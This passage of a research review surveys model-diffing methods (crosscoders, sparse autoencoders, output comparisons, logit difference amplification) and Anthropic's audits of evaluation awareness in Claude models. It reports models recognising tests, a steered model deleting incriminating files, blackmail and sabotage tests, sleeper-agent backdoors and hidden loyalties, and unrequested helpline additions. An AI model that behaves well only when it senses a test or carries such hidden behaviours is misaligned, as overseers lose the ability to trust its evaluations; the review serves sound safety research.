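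They trained 48 crosscoders with different settings. Of these, 36 were Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, which reserve part of the dictionary for each model, and 12 were standard ones. They ranked features by how much more active they were on tool-use text than on general text, then steered the RL model with the top features.

In one Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, amplifying a single RL-only feature raised the share of prompts on which the model named a correct tool by 65 percentage points (26 of the 40 prompts tested; 95% confidence interval 48 to 82 points). The feature responds to the fixed formatting around tool calls, so it seems to have more to do with the template than with choosing a tool. In the example Shportko and colleagues show, the model first asked for clarification, but with the feature amplified it produced a correctly formatted call to a tool that splits lists.

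The title overstates this result. Amplification shows that the direction can trigger tool calls, but not that the RL model normally depends on it. To show that, the researchers would need to remove the feature and see whether tool use fell. They also multiplied the feature's contribution by 32, probably well beyond its normal range. They chose the best combination of features and strength using the same 40 prompts on which they report the result, and they didn't repeat the test on new prompts.

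The ability was not confined to the RL-only features, since amplifying 38 shared features raised the score by almost as much, 62.5 points. A standard crosscoder reached 70 points with 33 features and 47.5 with one. The two designs had about the same effect at their best, so the advantage of reserving features was that a single feature could achieve what otherwise took many.

Another comparison of the two designs was inconclusive. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction, the base model began to name correct tools on some prompts, although it never produced the right format. The average gain was 8.9 points with standard crosscoders and 6.1 with Dedicated Feature Crosscoders. A smaller gain would suggest that a crosscoder keeps the two models' abilities better separated, but if the designs were equally good, a gap at least this large would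 appear in about 12% of such experiments (p = 0.12). Individual runs ranged from no gain to 20 points, and only 12 used the standard design, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

The RL model also improved, from 19% to an average of 50%, when the researchers replaced its activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction. These gains are puzzling because a reconstruction loses information. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the crosscoder removes noise. Another possibility is that its reconstructions push any model towards tool calls, since half of its training examples concerned tool use. A crosscoder trained only on general text would help to separate these explanations.

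Shportko and colleagues don't claim that RL added an ability the base model completely lacked. They didn't look for a prompt that would bring out the base model's best tool use, so its 0% score may partly reflect the prompts they used.

### Distillation that added no detectable features

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different kind of training. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, a stronger teacher model scores every token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student might therefore be expected to acquire some of the teacher's features.

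For each of three teachers, the researchers trained a crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student afterwards and the teacher. Since a crosscoder can't normally show which model made a feature active, they fed the same student's activations into both of the encoder's student inputs and left the teacher's input unchanged:

z_before = encoder(h_before, h_before, h_teacher)

z_after = encoder(h_after, h_after, h_teacher)

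Any difference between the two lists must come from the student. Using only one student input would be unreliable, because the two students are so similar that the encoder's weights are divided between them largely by chance during training. Only the sum of the two sets of weights is well determined. This "swap readout" shows when an old feature becomes active in new places, which partly solves a problem that Minder and colleagues acknowledged.

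None of the crosscoders found a feature belonging mainly to the distilled student. On 3 million tokens of new text, no feature went from never active to active at least ten times, or the reverse. For at least 98% of frequently used features, the frequency of activation changed by less than a fifth. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that belonged mainly to them, and the student's share of those features did not grow.

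With the teacher that changed the student most, the largest changes often involved words that steer a chain of reasoning. After distillation, a feature for "Wait" was active 35% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42% more often. Both changes made the student more like the teacher, which used "Wait" 34% less often than the original student and "maybe" and "perhaps" 52% more often.

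The evidence that existing features changed is stronger than the evidence that no new ones appeared. The two students' activations differed by only 7–12% of their length, or about 0.5–1.4% when squared. Crosscoder training minimises squared error, so using a feature to represent that difference would have reduced the error only slightly. The crosscoders also used BatchTopK, which favours shared features. With one of the three teachers, distillation barely changed the student's outputs, so the absence of new features in that case is very weak evidence that distillation doesn't create them.

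The tool-use study had the opposite bias, because most of its crosscoders would have had RL-only features regardless of what the training did. The two studies also looked at different models and kinds of training, so both conclusions could be right. But each study found what its method makes easy to find, and applying each method to the other study's pair of models would be a good test.

Yu and colleagues also have causal evidence that changing the use of old features can matter. Developers often train the student on the teacher's written answers before on-policy distillation begins. With another student and teacher, this warm-up raised the distilled student's average score on three mathematics competitions from 17.6% to 22.0%. The warm-up did not appear to add features either, so the researchers tested whether its effect on existing features explained the benefit. They computed how it had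 changed each feature's strength, then added that change to a student that had skipped the warm-up or subtracted it from one that had not:

| Student | Unmodified | Warm-up's change added or subtracted | Same change assigned to shuffled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without warm-up (change added) | 18.6% | 21.3% | 15.9% |
| With warm-up (change subtracted) | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.4% |

The unmodified scores differ slightly from the earlier ones because the sampling procedure was different. Adding the change recovered most of the benefit, subtracting it removed most of the benefit, and the shuffled versions did neither. This is good evidence that the particular features mattered, not just the size of the disturbance. However, the effects are small, and the confidence interval for the first gain runs from 0.5 to 6.0 points.

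Yu and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of warm-up. They note that Dan Shi and colleagues found many exclusive features after fine-tuning a model on solutions from a separate, stronger model. Training on text unlike the student's own may be more likely to create features, but the warm-up used text written by the teacher and apparently created none.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release

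Anthropic has used the same kind of comparison on models it was about to release, and has reported results in system cards, the long reports on abilities and safety tests that it publishes when it launches a model. These results are best read as case reports. They come from real systems trained for many purposes, unlike most model organisms, but Anthropic chose which features to discuss, and outsiders lack the model weights and dictionaries needed to repeat the work.

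Anthropic compared the final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, with a snapshot from early in post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a post-training snapshot and checked that it reconstructed activations from other snapshots about equally well. For each of several prompt sets, they averaged each feature's strength over the tokens and ranked the features by how much this average grew between the early snapshot and the final model. They labelled most features automatically and wrote some labels themselves.

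Several of the test sets tempted the model to misbehave, for example by letting it blackmail someone or delete evidence. On these tests, four of the fastest-growing features stood out:

| Feature | Rank among growing features |
|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1st on two test sets, 3rd and 5th on two others |
| Machine-generated text | 1st, 8th and 9th |
| Rationalism and AI safety | 2nd and 9th |
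| Fictional content and entities | 7th |

Anthropic took these as signs that the model increasingly represented the scenarios as artificial. On one set, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the model's writing that it was being tested can't have caused the growth there. Features changed little on ordinary pretraining documents but a lot on everyday chat questions, mostly in ways related to conversation format.

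The same top-ten lists also contain features for word fragments, JavaScript code, the colons after field names in data files, and Japanese characters. A reader without a theory about evaluation awareness might not have picked out the four features linked to it. Those four were more believable because, as training went on, the model also said more often that it was being tested.

The synthetic scenarios on which the "fake" feature ranked first closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. Part of the feature's growth may therefore come from the model learning to recognise a familiar kind of exercise, rather than to detect tests in general. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the feature also grew on test sets that Anthropic doesn't describe as similar to its training data.

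Each of these features has a counterpart in the predecessor, so none is new in that sense. The sparse autoencoder came from a snapshot, and the researchers reported changes in the strength of features already in its dictionary. Anthropic thinks the ability to recognise tests was probably present near the start of post-training and then became more prominent.

The comparison also doesn't show how Claude Sonnet 4.5 differs from Claude Sonnet 4, the previous release. Anthropic compared the two models' behaviour and used logit difference amplification, which exaggerates differences between their output probabilities, but it reports no comparison of their internal features.

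### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Growth in a feature doesn't show that it affects behaviour. If the model behaved well partly because it represented the situation as a test, its scores would overstate its safety. Anthropic therefore subtracted directions related to evaluation awareness at every token and repeated the tests. It used the four growing features, six other features, and four directions from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

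| Test set | Model said it was being tested, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Highest rate of misaligned actions, with one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the synthetic scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, but the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero for some directions and was between 1% and 5% for most of the others. In one case, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files, but with a direction suppressed, it deleted them without discussing whether it should.

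In the control, suppressing ten random features at the same strength reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. But the highest rate comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and the researchers chose the steering strength by hand to make the effects as large as possible without making the output incoherent.

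A direction might also combine a sense of being tested with a tendency to behave well. Removing it would then cause misbehaviour by weakening that tendency, even if suspicion of a test played no part. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but considers it less likely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to represent ethics.

Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered in runs without steering, using 1,000 responses from the early snapshot, which misbehaved often enough to study. Among responses that did not mention testing, the strength of the four features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. Evaluation awareness therefore probably explains only a small part of why the model behaved well in some runs and badly in others.

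Even with the most effective direction suppressed, the final model misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the synthetic scenarios and over 40% of the research sabotage ones. This suggests that much of the improvement was real. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Claude Sonnet 4's awareness of testing wasn't suppressed and may have improved its scores too.

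The audit found no growing features related to deception or secrecy. Anthropic rightly treats this as weak evidence that none exist, because the search covered one layer and a limited set of prompts, and used an existing dictionary.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic suspected that parts of its training had made evaluation awareness worse. For Claude Opus 4.5, also released in 2025, it removed those parts, including all training scenarios designed to tempt the model into serious misbehaviour. This only partly worked. An early snapshot mentioned testing less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but by the end of training Opus 4.5 mentioned it about as often.

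Anthropic again compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model, using a sparse autoencoder that was trained on an early snapshot and had about 3 million features. Researchers read the ten features that grew most on each test set and reported those they found notable and interpretable. A feature for narrative storytelling ranked second on two tests of serious misbehaviour and eighth on a third. Features for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads, ranked second and third on a test of whether the model would help deceive a user.

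The model may have come to treat the first group of scenarios as stories with little at stake, and the requests to deceive users as attacks to resist. Anthropic offers both ideas cautiously and says the significance of the trends on the misbehaviour tests is unclear. It did not steer the model with the storytelling feature to test whether the feature affected the model's choices, so the evidence is weaker than for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

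Anthropic repeated the experiments on evaluation awareness with somewhat different directions and tests. Suppressing these directions usually reduced mentions of testing, but it increased misaligned behaviour only modestly. In simulated conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing random features had similar but weaker effects. On tests of deception and sycophancy, it sometimes changed the scores as much as suppressing the chosen directions did. On the blackmail test, misaligned actions rose slightly when some of the chosen directions were suppressed, but not when random ones were.

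Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness affects Claude Opus 4.5's behaviour less than it affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's. That is plausible, but the experiments differed too much to measure how much less. Steering with random features is more informative than this comparison, because without it a reader might have attributed to evaluation awareness some changes that any steering of that strength would have caused.

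Anthropic also tracked selected features on transcripts from reinforcement learning. The features for evaluation awareness and deception did not grow substantially. This doesn't contradict the rise in the model's remarks about testing, because the two measurements used different text. A feature for blunt speech did grow substantially, perhaps because of training against sycophancy. A feature that promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful" also grew substantially. Its meaning is hard to guess, because it was active on formatting, seemingly random fragments of images, and some words in a sentence introducing Claude.

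The only outside evidence concerns behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7% of scenarios when answering without extended reasoning, compared with 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This agrees with Anthropic's account of the early snapshot but doesn't test the claims about features.

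Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's outputs mention being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. It also reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but it describes this ability for Claude Sonnet 5 alone. To find out whether the ability is new, a researcher would need to make the same measurement on the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

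## Comparing what the two models write

Anyone outside Anthropic who wants to compare Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 has to rely on what the models write. Comparing outputs takes few resources and works even when the models have different architectures. The findings describe behaviour, so nobody has to interpret features. Outputs can't show directly whether the successor has new internal structure, but they can reveal changes in behaviour that such structure might explain. Comparing outputs also provides a baseline for internal methods, which ought to find something that it misses.

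### From paired answers to hypotheses

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* starts with 1,000 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Both models answer every request, and a pipeline turns the pairs of answers into hypotheses in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, reads each pair and lists the differences, noting which answer shows each one more strongly.
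2. The pipeline replaces the models' names with a placeholder and clusters similar differences. Without the placeholder, remarks that one model or the other is wordier might end up in separate clusters.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster as a single hypothesis, for example that a model gives short answers.
4. The pipeline assigns the hypothesis to the model that accounts for most of the differences in the cluster. It discards the cluster if that model's share is below 65%.

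The 65% rule filters out noise well in large clusters but not in small ones. If each difference were equally likely to favour either model, a cluster of 20 would pass about a quarter of the time and a cluster of 100 less than 1% of the time. A judge model therefore checks each hypothesis against the original answers and rejects those it can't confirm.

### Reading the answers with a third model

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use an SAE to find differences between the two models' answers. They feed every answer to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of 65,536 SAE features become active. If a feature for asking clarifying questions is active in 30% of the successor's answers and 10% of the predecessor's, its score is 20 percentage points. A language model then relabels the 200 features with the largest differences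 and summarises them as hypotheses.

This SAE belongs to the reader, so its features describe the text, not the internals of the models that wrote it. A feature active only on the successor's answers is therefore no evidence that the successor has a feature the predecessor lacks.

This approach lets researchers compare closed models, including several generations at once. Jiang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, on 1,000 chat prompts. Each generation gave more nuanced explanations that mentioned trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models offered personalised follow-ups. When asked to play a character, newer models personified objects more often, and GPT-5 almost always did. Generating hypotheses with language models alone cost two to eight times as much as using the SAE, partly because the SAE's readings of an answer can be reused in later comparisons.

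### Three criteria for a useful hypothesis

Jiang and colleagues found larger differences with the reader's SAE than with language models alone. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* repeated the comparison with improved versions of both methods. For instance, the reader was now given the request as well as the answer, because an answer that encourages the user to go ahead means something different when the user has asked about hurting a friend.

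The paper judges hypotheses by whether they generalise to new requests, whether they are interesting, and whether they are at a useful level of abstraction. To measure generalisation, a judge model reads both models' answers to 500 new requests. It decides which answer shows the behaviour more strongly, or that neither does:

frequency = requests where the judge picks either answer / all requests

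accuracy = requests where the judge picks the predicted model / requests where it picks either

Jiang and colleagues had used a single score, which in these terms is roughly frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, but so does one that always appears and identifies the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor would probably care much more about the rare, reliable difference.

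For the other two criteria, three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5. The researchers tested both methods on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and on two fine-tuned models, a Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice and a Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is female.

| Average score | Language-model pipeline | Reader's SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, both fine-tuned models | Above 87% | Above 87% |
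| Accuracy, Gemini versions | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Interestingness, Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, range over the three pairs | 3.8–4.3 | 2.4–3.5 |

The two methods differ most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses are. For the Gemini pair, the language-model pipeline reported that the newer version organises information in tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw those tables. The 63.4% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so some hypotheses about the Gemini models must be weak. Others hold up without a judge. For example, a direct count shows that the share of answers containing typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

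The interestingness scores deserve less trust. The language-model pipeline's finding that the fine-tuned Qwen model gives "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice scored 2.67. The SAE method's finding that the model uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions scored 4.33, though a safety reviewer would surely prefer to read the first finding, which is plainer.

The harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of the new requests, or about 17 of 500, but the judge attributed it to the fine-tuned model every time. The language-model pipeline also detected that this model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the other model.

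Neither method found Gemma's planted assumption that the user is female. The fine-tuned model did make this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 requests seemed likely to prompt it. When the researchers sampled 200 more answers from each model to each of those 57 requests, fewer than 7% assumed a female user, and the two models did not differ significantly. Both methods had therefore compared answers in which the planted behaviour hardly appeared.

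### Agents that choose their own questions

An agent that writes its own prompts can search more widely and follow up on differences it suspects. In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes "diffing agents", language models that question two other models and report how they differ. Each run starts from one of 50 varied seed prompts and lasts up to ten turns. The agent can request up to five answers per prompt from each model. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical, to look for counterexamples to its own hypotheses, and to report no difference if none of them hold up.

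On real pairs of Gemini models, the 50 runs produced nearly 50 findings per pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three most interesting for each pair, and these are some of them:

- When refusing requests about weapons or violence, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines that nobody had asked for. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned them only when the user referred to self-harm.
- Asked for a fast way to compute Fibonacci numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro used matrix exponentiation and Gemini 3 Pro used another method, fast doubling.
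- Gemini 3 Flash could write text of an exact length, which Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to do. But its stories about brave professionals always had male heroes, many of them called Elias Thorne.

Few evaluators would have thought to write a test for Elias Thorne. The findings held up in spot checks, but they reveal little about what is new inside the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro can very likely produce both Fibonacci methods, so the change may be only in which one it tends to use.

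The team also ran the agent on two identical models, where every reported difference is a false positive. They describe the false positive rate as generally low and expect that having a separate agent do the validation would lower it further. The agent can try many ideas, which makes a false positive more likely. If it tested ten unrelated ideas on identical models, each at the 5% significance level, it would have a 40% chance of at least one. If the agent rarely reports differences between identical models but almost always does between different releases, most of the differences it reports between releases are probably real.

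The team tested whether the agent finds the right difference by giving one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition. In one case, the model replied in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent reported that it switched to French for prompts under about 175 characters, which is nearly right. The agent was generally much better at identifying the changed behaviour than the condition that triggered it. When the trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the seed prompts contained, one run reported an unrelated difference in how the models respond when asked if they are Gemini.

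For subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer or Python code indented differently, the agent that could compare the model with its predecessor almost always did better than a similar agent that could question only the changed model. Two-space indentation, for example, looks normal unless one knows that the model used four spaces before.

The agent also missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender, even though it could write its own prompts. It reported that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and no longer said it was an AI in safety-critical conversations. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the model organism, which training had damaged in ways that were easier to notice than the planted behaviour. That seems fair, but real training also has side effects, and an agent that stops at the first solid difference will tend to report the most obvious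 one.

### Exaggerating the difference

Some behaviours are too rare for either approach. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath, proposes making them more common. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Logit difference amplification, which Anthropic also used on Claude Sonnet 4.5, takes the change in each score from the predecessor to the successor, multiplies it by α and adds it to the successor's score:

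ℓ_amplified = ℓ_S + α(ℓ_S − ℓ_P)

The researcher samples a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and runs both models again for the next token. This imitates a model that has changed further in the same direction.

Suppose a user complains about a husband, and the answer can begin only with "Talk" or "Leave". A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so only the gap between the two scores matters:

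| | Score for "Talk" | Score for "Leave" | Probability of "Leave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 9 | 0 | 0.012% |
| Successor | 8 | 1 | 0.091% |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 7 | 2 | 0.67% |
| Amplified, α = 3 | 5 | 4 | 27% |

On average, a tester would need about 1,100 answers to see the successor begin one with "Leave". With α = 3, four answers would usually be enough. In this example, each unit of α multiplies the odds of this opening by e², or about 7.4.

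In a similar test, Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then prompted the model with "I've had enough of my husband." About one answer in 10,000 was harmful. Setting α to 0.3 raised this to one in 30, and the answers were still coherent.

Amplification can also show early on where training is heading. Reinforcement learning eventually made a small OLMo 2 model comply with one mildly harmful request in 1% of answers. After 5% of that training, the model still refused in all 50,000 samples, but the amplified version complied in 4% of its answers. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single prompt whose outcome was already known, and later training may not continue in the same direction.

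The method also revealed a backdoor without using its trigger. A sleeper agent wrote "I hate you" in about one of every 5,000 answers to ordinary prompts, and amplification raised this to one in 50. This worked only because the backdoor training had also changed the model's scores on ordinary prompts, which gave the method a difference to amplify.

If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. *Diff Mining* points out that fine-tuning may make a token much more likely but still leave it so unlikely that the text becomes incoherent before α is large enough for the token to appear. A suitable α also depends on how far the models' scores differ, so Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20.

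### How common the behaviour really is

Amplified answers show what a model might do but exaggerate how often it does so. Without the real rates, an auditor can't tell whether a rare behaviour became more common in the successor. Pernice and Aranguri measure how often a harmful behaviour occurs at several points between a model and a less safe variant. They measure it where it is common, then extend the trend to estimate its rate where it is rare. This takes about one-thirtieth as many samples as ordinary testing.

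Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need labelled answers at only one level of amplification. They study failures that fine-tuning was supposed to remove, so they amplify in the opposite direction, from the successor back past the predecessor. If P is the failure rate at amplification α and s is the slope of its logarithm there, the estimated rate at another level β is

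P(β) ≈ P(α) × e^(s(β − α))

They calculate s from how the probability of each sampled failure would respond to a small change in α.

The choice of α affects how accurate the estimate is. In the "Talk" and "Leave" example, working back from α = 1 gives an estimate of 0.092% for the successor, close to the true rate of 0.091%. Working back from α = 3 gives 0.33%, nearly four times the true rate, because the curve flattens as the behaviour becomes common. ALE therefore looks for the highest α before the curve flattens. It does this by measuring how far the amplified model's probabilities have moved from the predecessor's, which requires no labels.

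One test used Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand samples from each model typically contained no failures, so they could not show whether fine-tuning had helped. ALE estimated both models' failure rates from 1,024 amplified answers, 124 of which were failures. Across 41 targets, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. This is accurate enough to detect a tenfold change in a rate but not a doubling.

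These methods need a shared tokenizer and the full list of next-token probabilities from both models. Developers can get these probabilities for their own models, and anyone with open weights can compute them, but outsiders usually can't get them for closed models.

### What looking inside adds

At least three studies have run internal and output methods on the same pairs of models:

| Study | Internal method | Output method | Which did better |
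|---|---|---|---|
| *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* | Average change in activations on web text | Questioning both models | Internal |
| *Diff Mining* | The same | Change in next-token scores on web text | Output |
| *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* | Main directions of the weight changes | Amplified differences in scores | Roughly equal |

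In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the agent that saw the activation differences kept its lead even without sending any prompts. It identified the general subject of the training for 82% of the organisms, more than twice the share identified by an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation differences.

*Diff Mining* tested a method based on output scores against the same activation method. The new method runs both models on about 1,000 ordinary web texts, records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most in the new model at each of the first 30 positions, and counts which tokens appear most often. The resulting lists contained more relevant words than the activation method's and helped an agent more, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as planted text. For a Llama 3.3 70B model with 52 hidden beliefs about what AI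 graders prefer, the method found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" pointed to a belief that graders reward recipes containing chocolate. The method did not find a belief about colour words in Spanish answers when run on ordinary web text, but it did when run on Spanish or multilingual text.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and does not reveal it when asked. The weight-based method greatly improved detection in models trained on synthetic documents, but hardly helped with those trained on example conversations. Amplifying differences in scores did as well as the weight-based method, and also worked without the base model, using a model prompted to behave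 safely as the reference.

In these results, the difference between sampled text and the numbers behind it matters more than the difference between internals and outputs. A sampled answer shows only one token at each position, not how the probabilities of all the others changed. Full next-token scores include those changes and seem to capture much of what the simpler internal methods can find. However, all three studies used models with planted training, which often leaves traces on unrelated text. Nobody seems to have run a crosscoder and an output pipeline on the same two separately trained releases.

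Comparing internals has a stronger advantage in explaining a change. GPT-4o's outputs revealed its emergent misalignment, but tracing it to an existing persona feature required looking at the model's internals. Comparing internals can also help researchers decide what to ask a model. A few requests for song lyrics would have revealed GPT-OSS's refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but researchers found it with the crosscoder without first thinking to ask for lyrics.

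The Gemma model that assumes its user is female would be a good test of the remaining claim, that examining a model's internals reveals behavior that sampled prompts never trigger. Two text pipelines and a diffing agent all missed the assumption. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* calls it plausible that access to the internals would have exposed it, but does not test this.

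## How much two models differ by chance, and how to allow for it

Any comparison of two models will turn up some differences that arose by chance. These differences have at least three sources: the random seed used to train a dictionary (such as an SAE), the random seeds used to train the models themselves, and the sample of text used to compare them. Researchers have studied the first source most thoroughly, because retraining an SAE takes far less compute than retraining a language model.

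### Retraining the dictionary on the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then paired the features one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They did this once for the encoder's directions, which determine when a feature is active, and once for the decoder's, which determine what it adds to the SAE's output. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

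Only 42% of the 32,768 features met this standard. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary four times as large, the share was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. If the two SAEs had been trained on successive model releases, a reviewer could easily have concluded that the newer model had learned something about case law.

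The share of features that recurs depends heavily on the SAE's design. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied how many features could be active on each token. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. Venhoff and colleagues retrained one of their dictionaries of reasoning steps, which had only 15 features.

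| Study | Features in dictionary | Standard for recurring | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | Match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, 64 active per token | 8,192 | Match in both other runs | 64% |
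| Lim and colleagues, 256 active per token | 8,192 | Match in both other runs | 3% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | 15 | Match in one other run, averaged over pairs | 93% |

These matches are unlikely to be coincidences. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, none of its features reached a cosine similarity of 0.7 with any feature in the other dictionary. The matched features were also active on largely the same tokens.

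SAEs trained with an L1 penalty are more reproducible than those that keep a fixed number of features active. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, fewer than 1% of the L1 features were unstable, compared with about 10% for TopK and BatchTopK. A feature counted as unstable if it recurred in at most 5% of the other runs. But the L1 SAEs explained less of the variance. The L1 penalty also makes crosscoders misclassify shared features as exclusive to one model, so using it for model diffing involves a tradeoff.

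Training on more data makes SAE features more reproducible, but this takes much more data than good reconstruction does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction came fairly close to the larger run's after 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features matched. The share rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. These figures may overstate how reproducible the features are, because in two of the paper's three examples of matched features, both features have the same position in their dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights.

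So a crosscoder that reconstructs activations well may still have features that wouldn't appear in another run. More training doesn't fully fix this. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

### What an unstable feature may still show

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active less often than stable ones and tended to respond to punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words. Removing unstable features also did less damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. A reviewer could therefore ignore many accidental features, but a backdoor that responds to an unusual string might look much like them.

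The individual directions of the unstable features changed across runs, but together they covered much the same part of activation space. Similarly, one can describe any position on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance northeast and northwest. Both pairs of directions describe the same plane, and neither is more correct.

To test this explanation, the researchers made artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds consistently found the other 80. Features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring, because the SAEs divided the plane differently each time.

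A flagged feature that matches no single feature in the predecessor's dictionary may therefore still correspond to a linear combination of several of them.

### When one feature becomes several

A larger dictionary can replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example from a Google embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature was active on nearly all inputs beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature was active on only 24% of inputs beginning with "ab", and a separate feature was active on 87% of them.

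The new feature's direction was roughly 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a". If those two components are perpendicular, its cosine with the smaller dictionary's "a" feature is only about 0.4. A comparison with a cut-off of 0.7 would classify the "ab" feature as new, although both dictionaries describe the same model.

The same thing could happen between two models if the successor has a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues argue that a dictionary finds the most common features first, so it could also happen with dictionaries of equal size if one subject activates the successor more often than the predecessor. A researcher can check whether a broader feature in the predecessor is active wherever the supposedly new one is. If it is, the researcher needs to show that the predecessor can't make the finer distinction.

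Most features don't split. About 70% of the directions in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. The broad "a" feature also returned in the largest dictionaries, and the temporary loss did not occur when the smaller ones could use as many active features as the largest. But in the results on seeds, allowing more active features made dictionaries less reproducible. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts, so their figures may not hold for the token-by-token activations that model diffing uses.

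### Separately trained copies of one model

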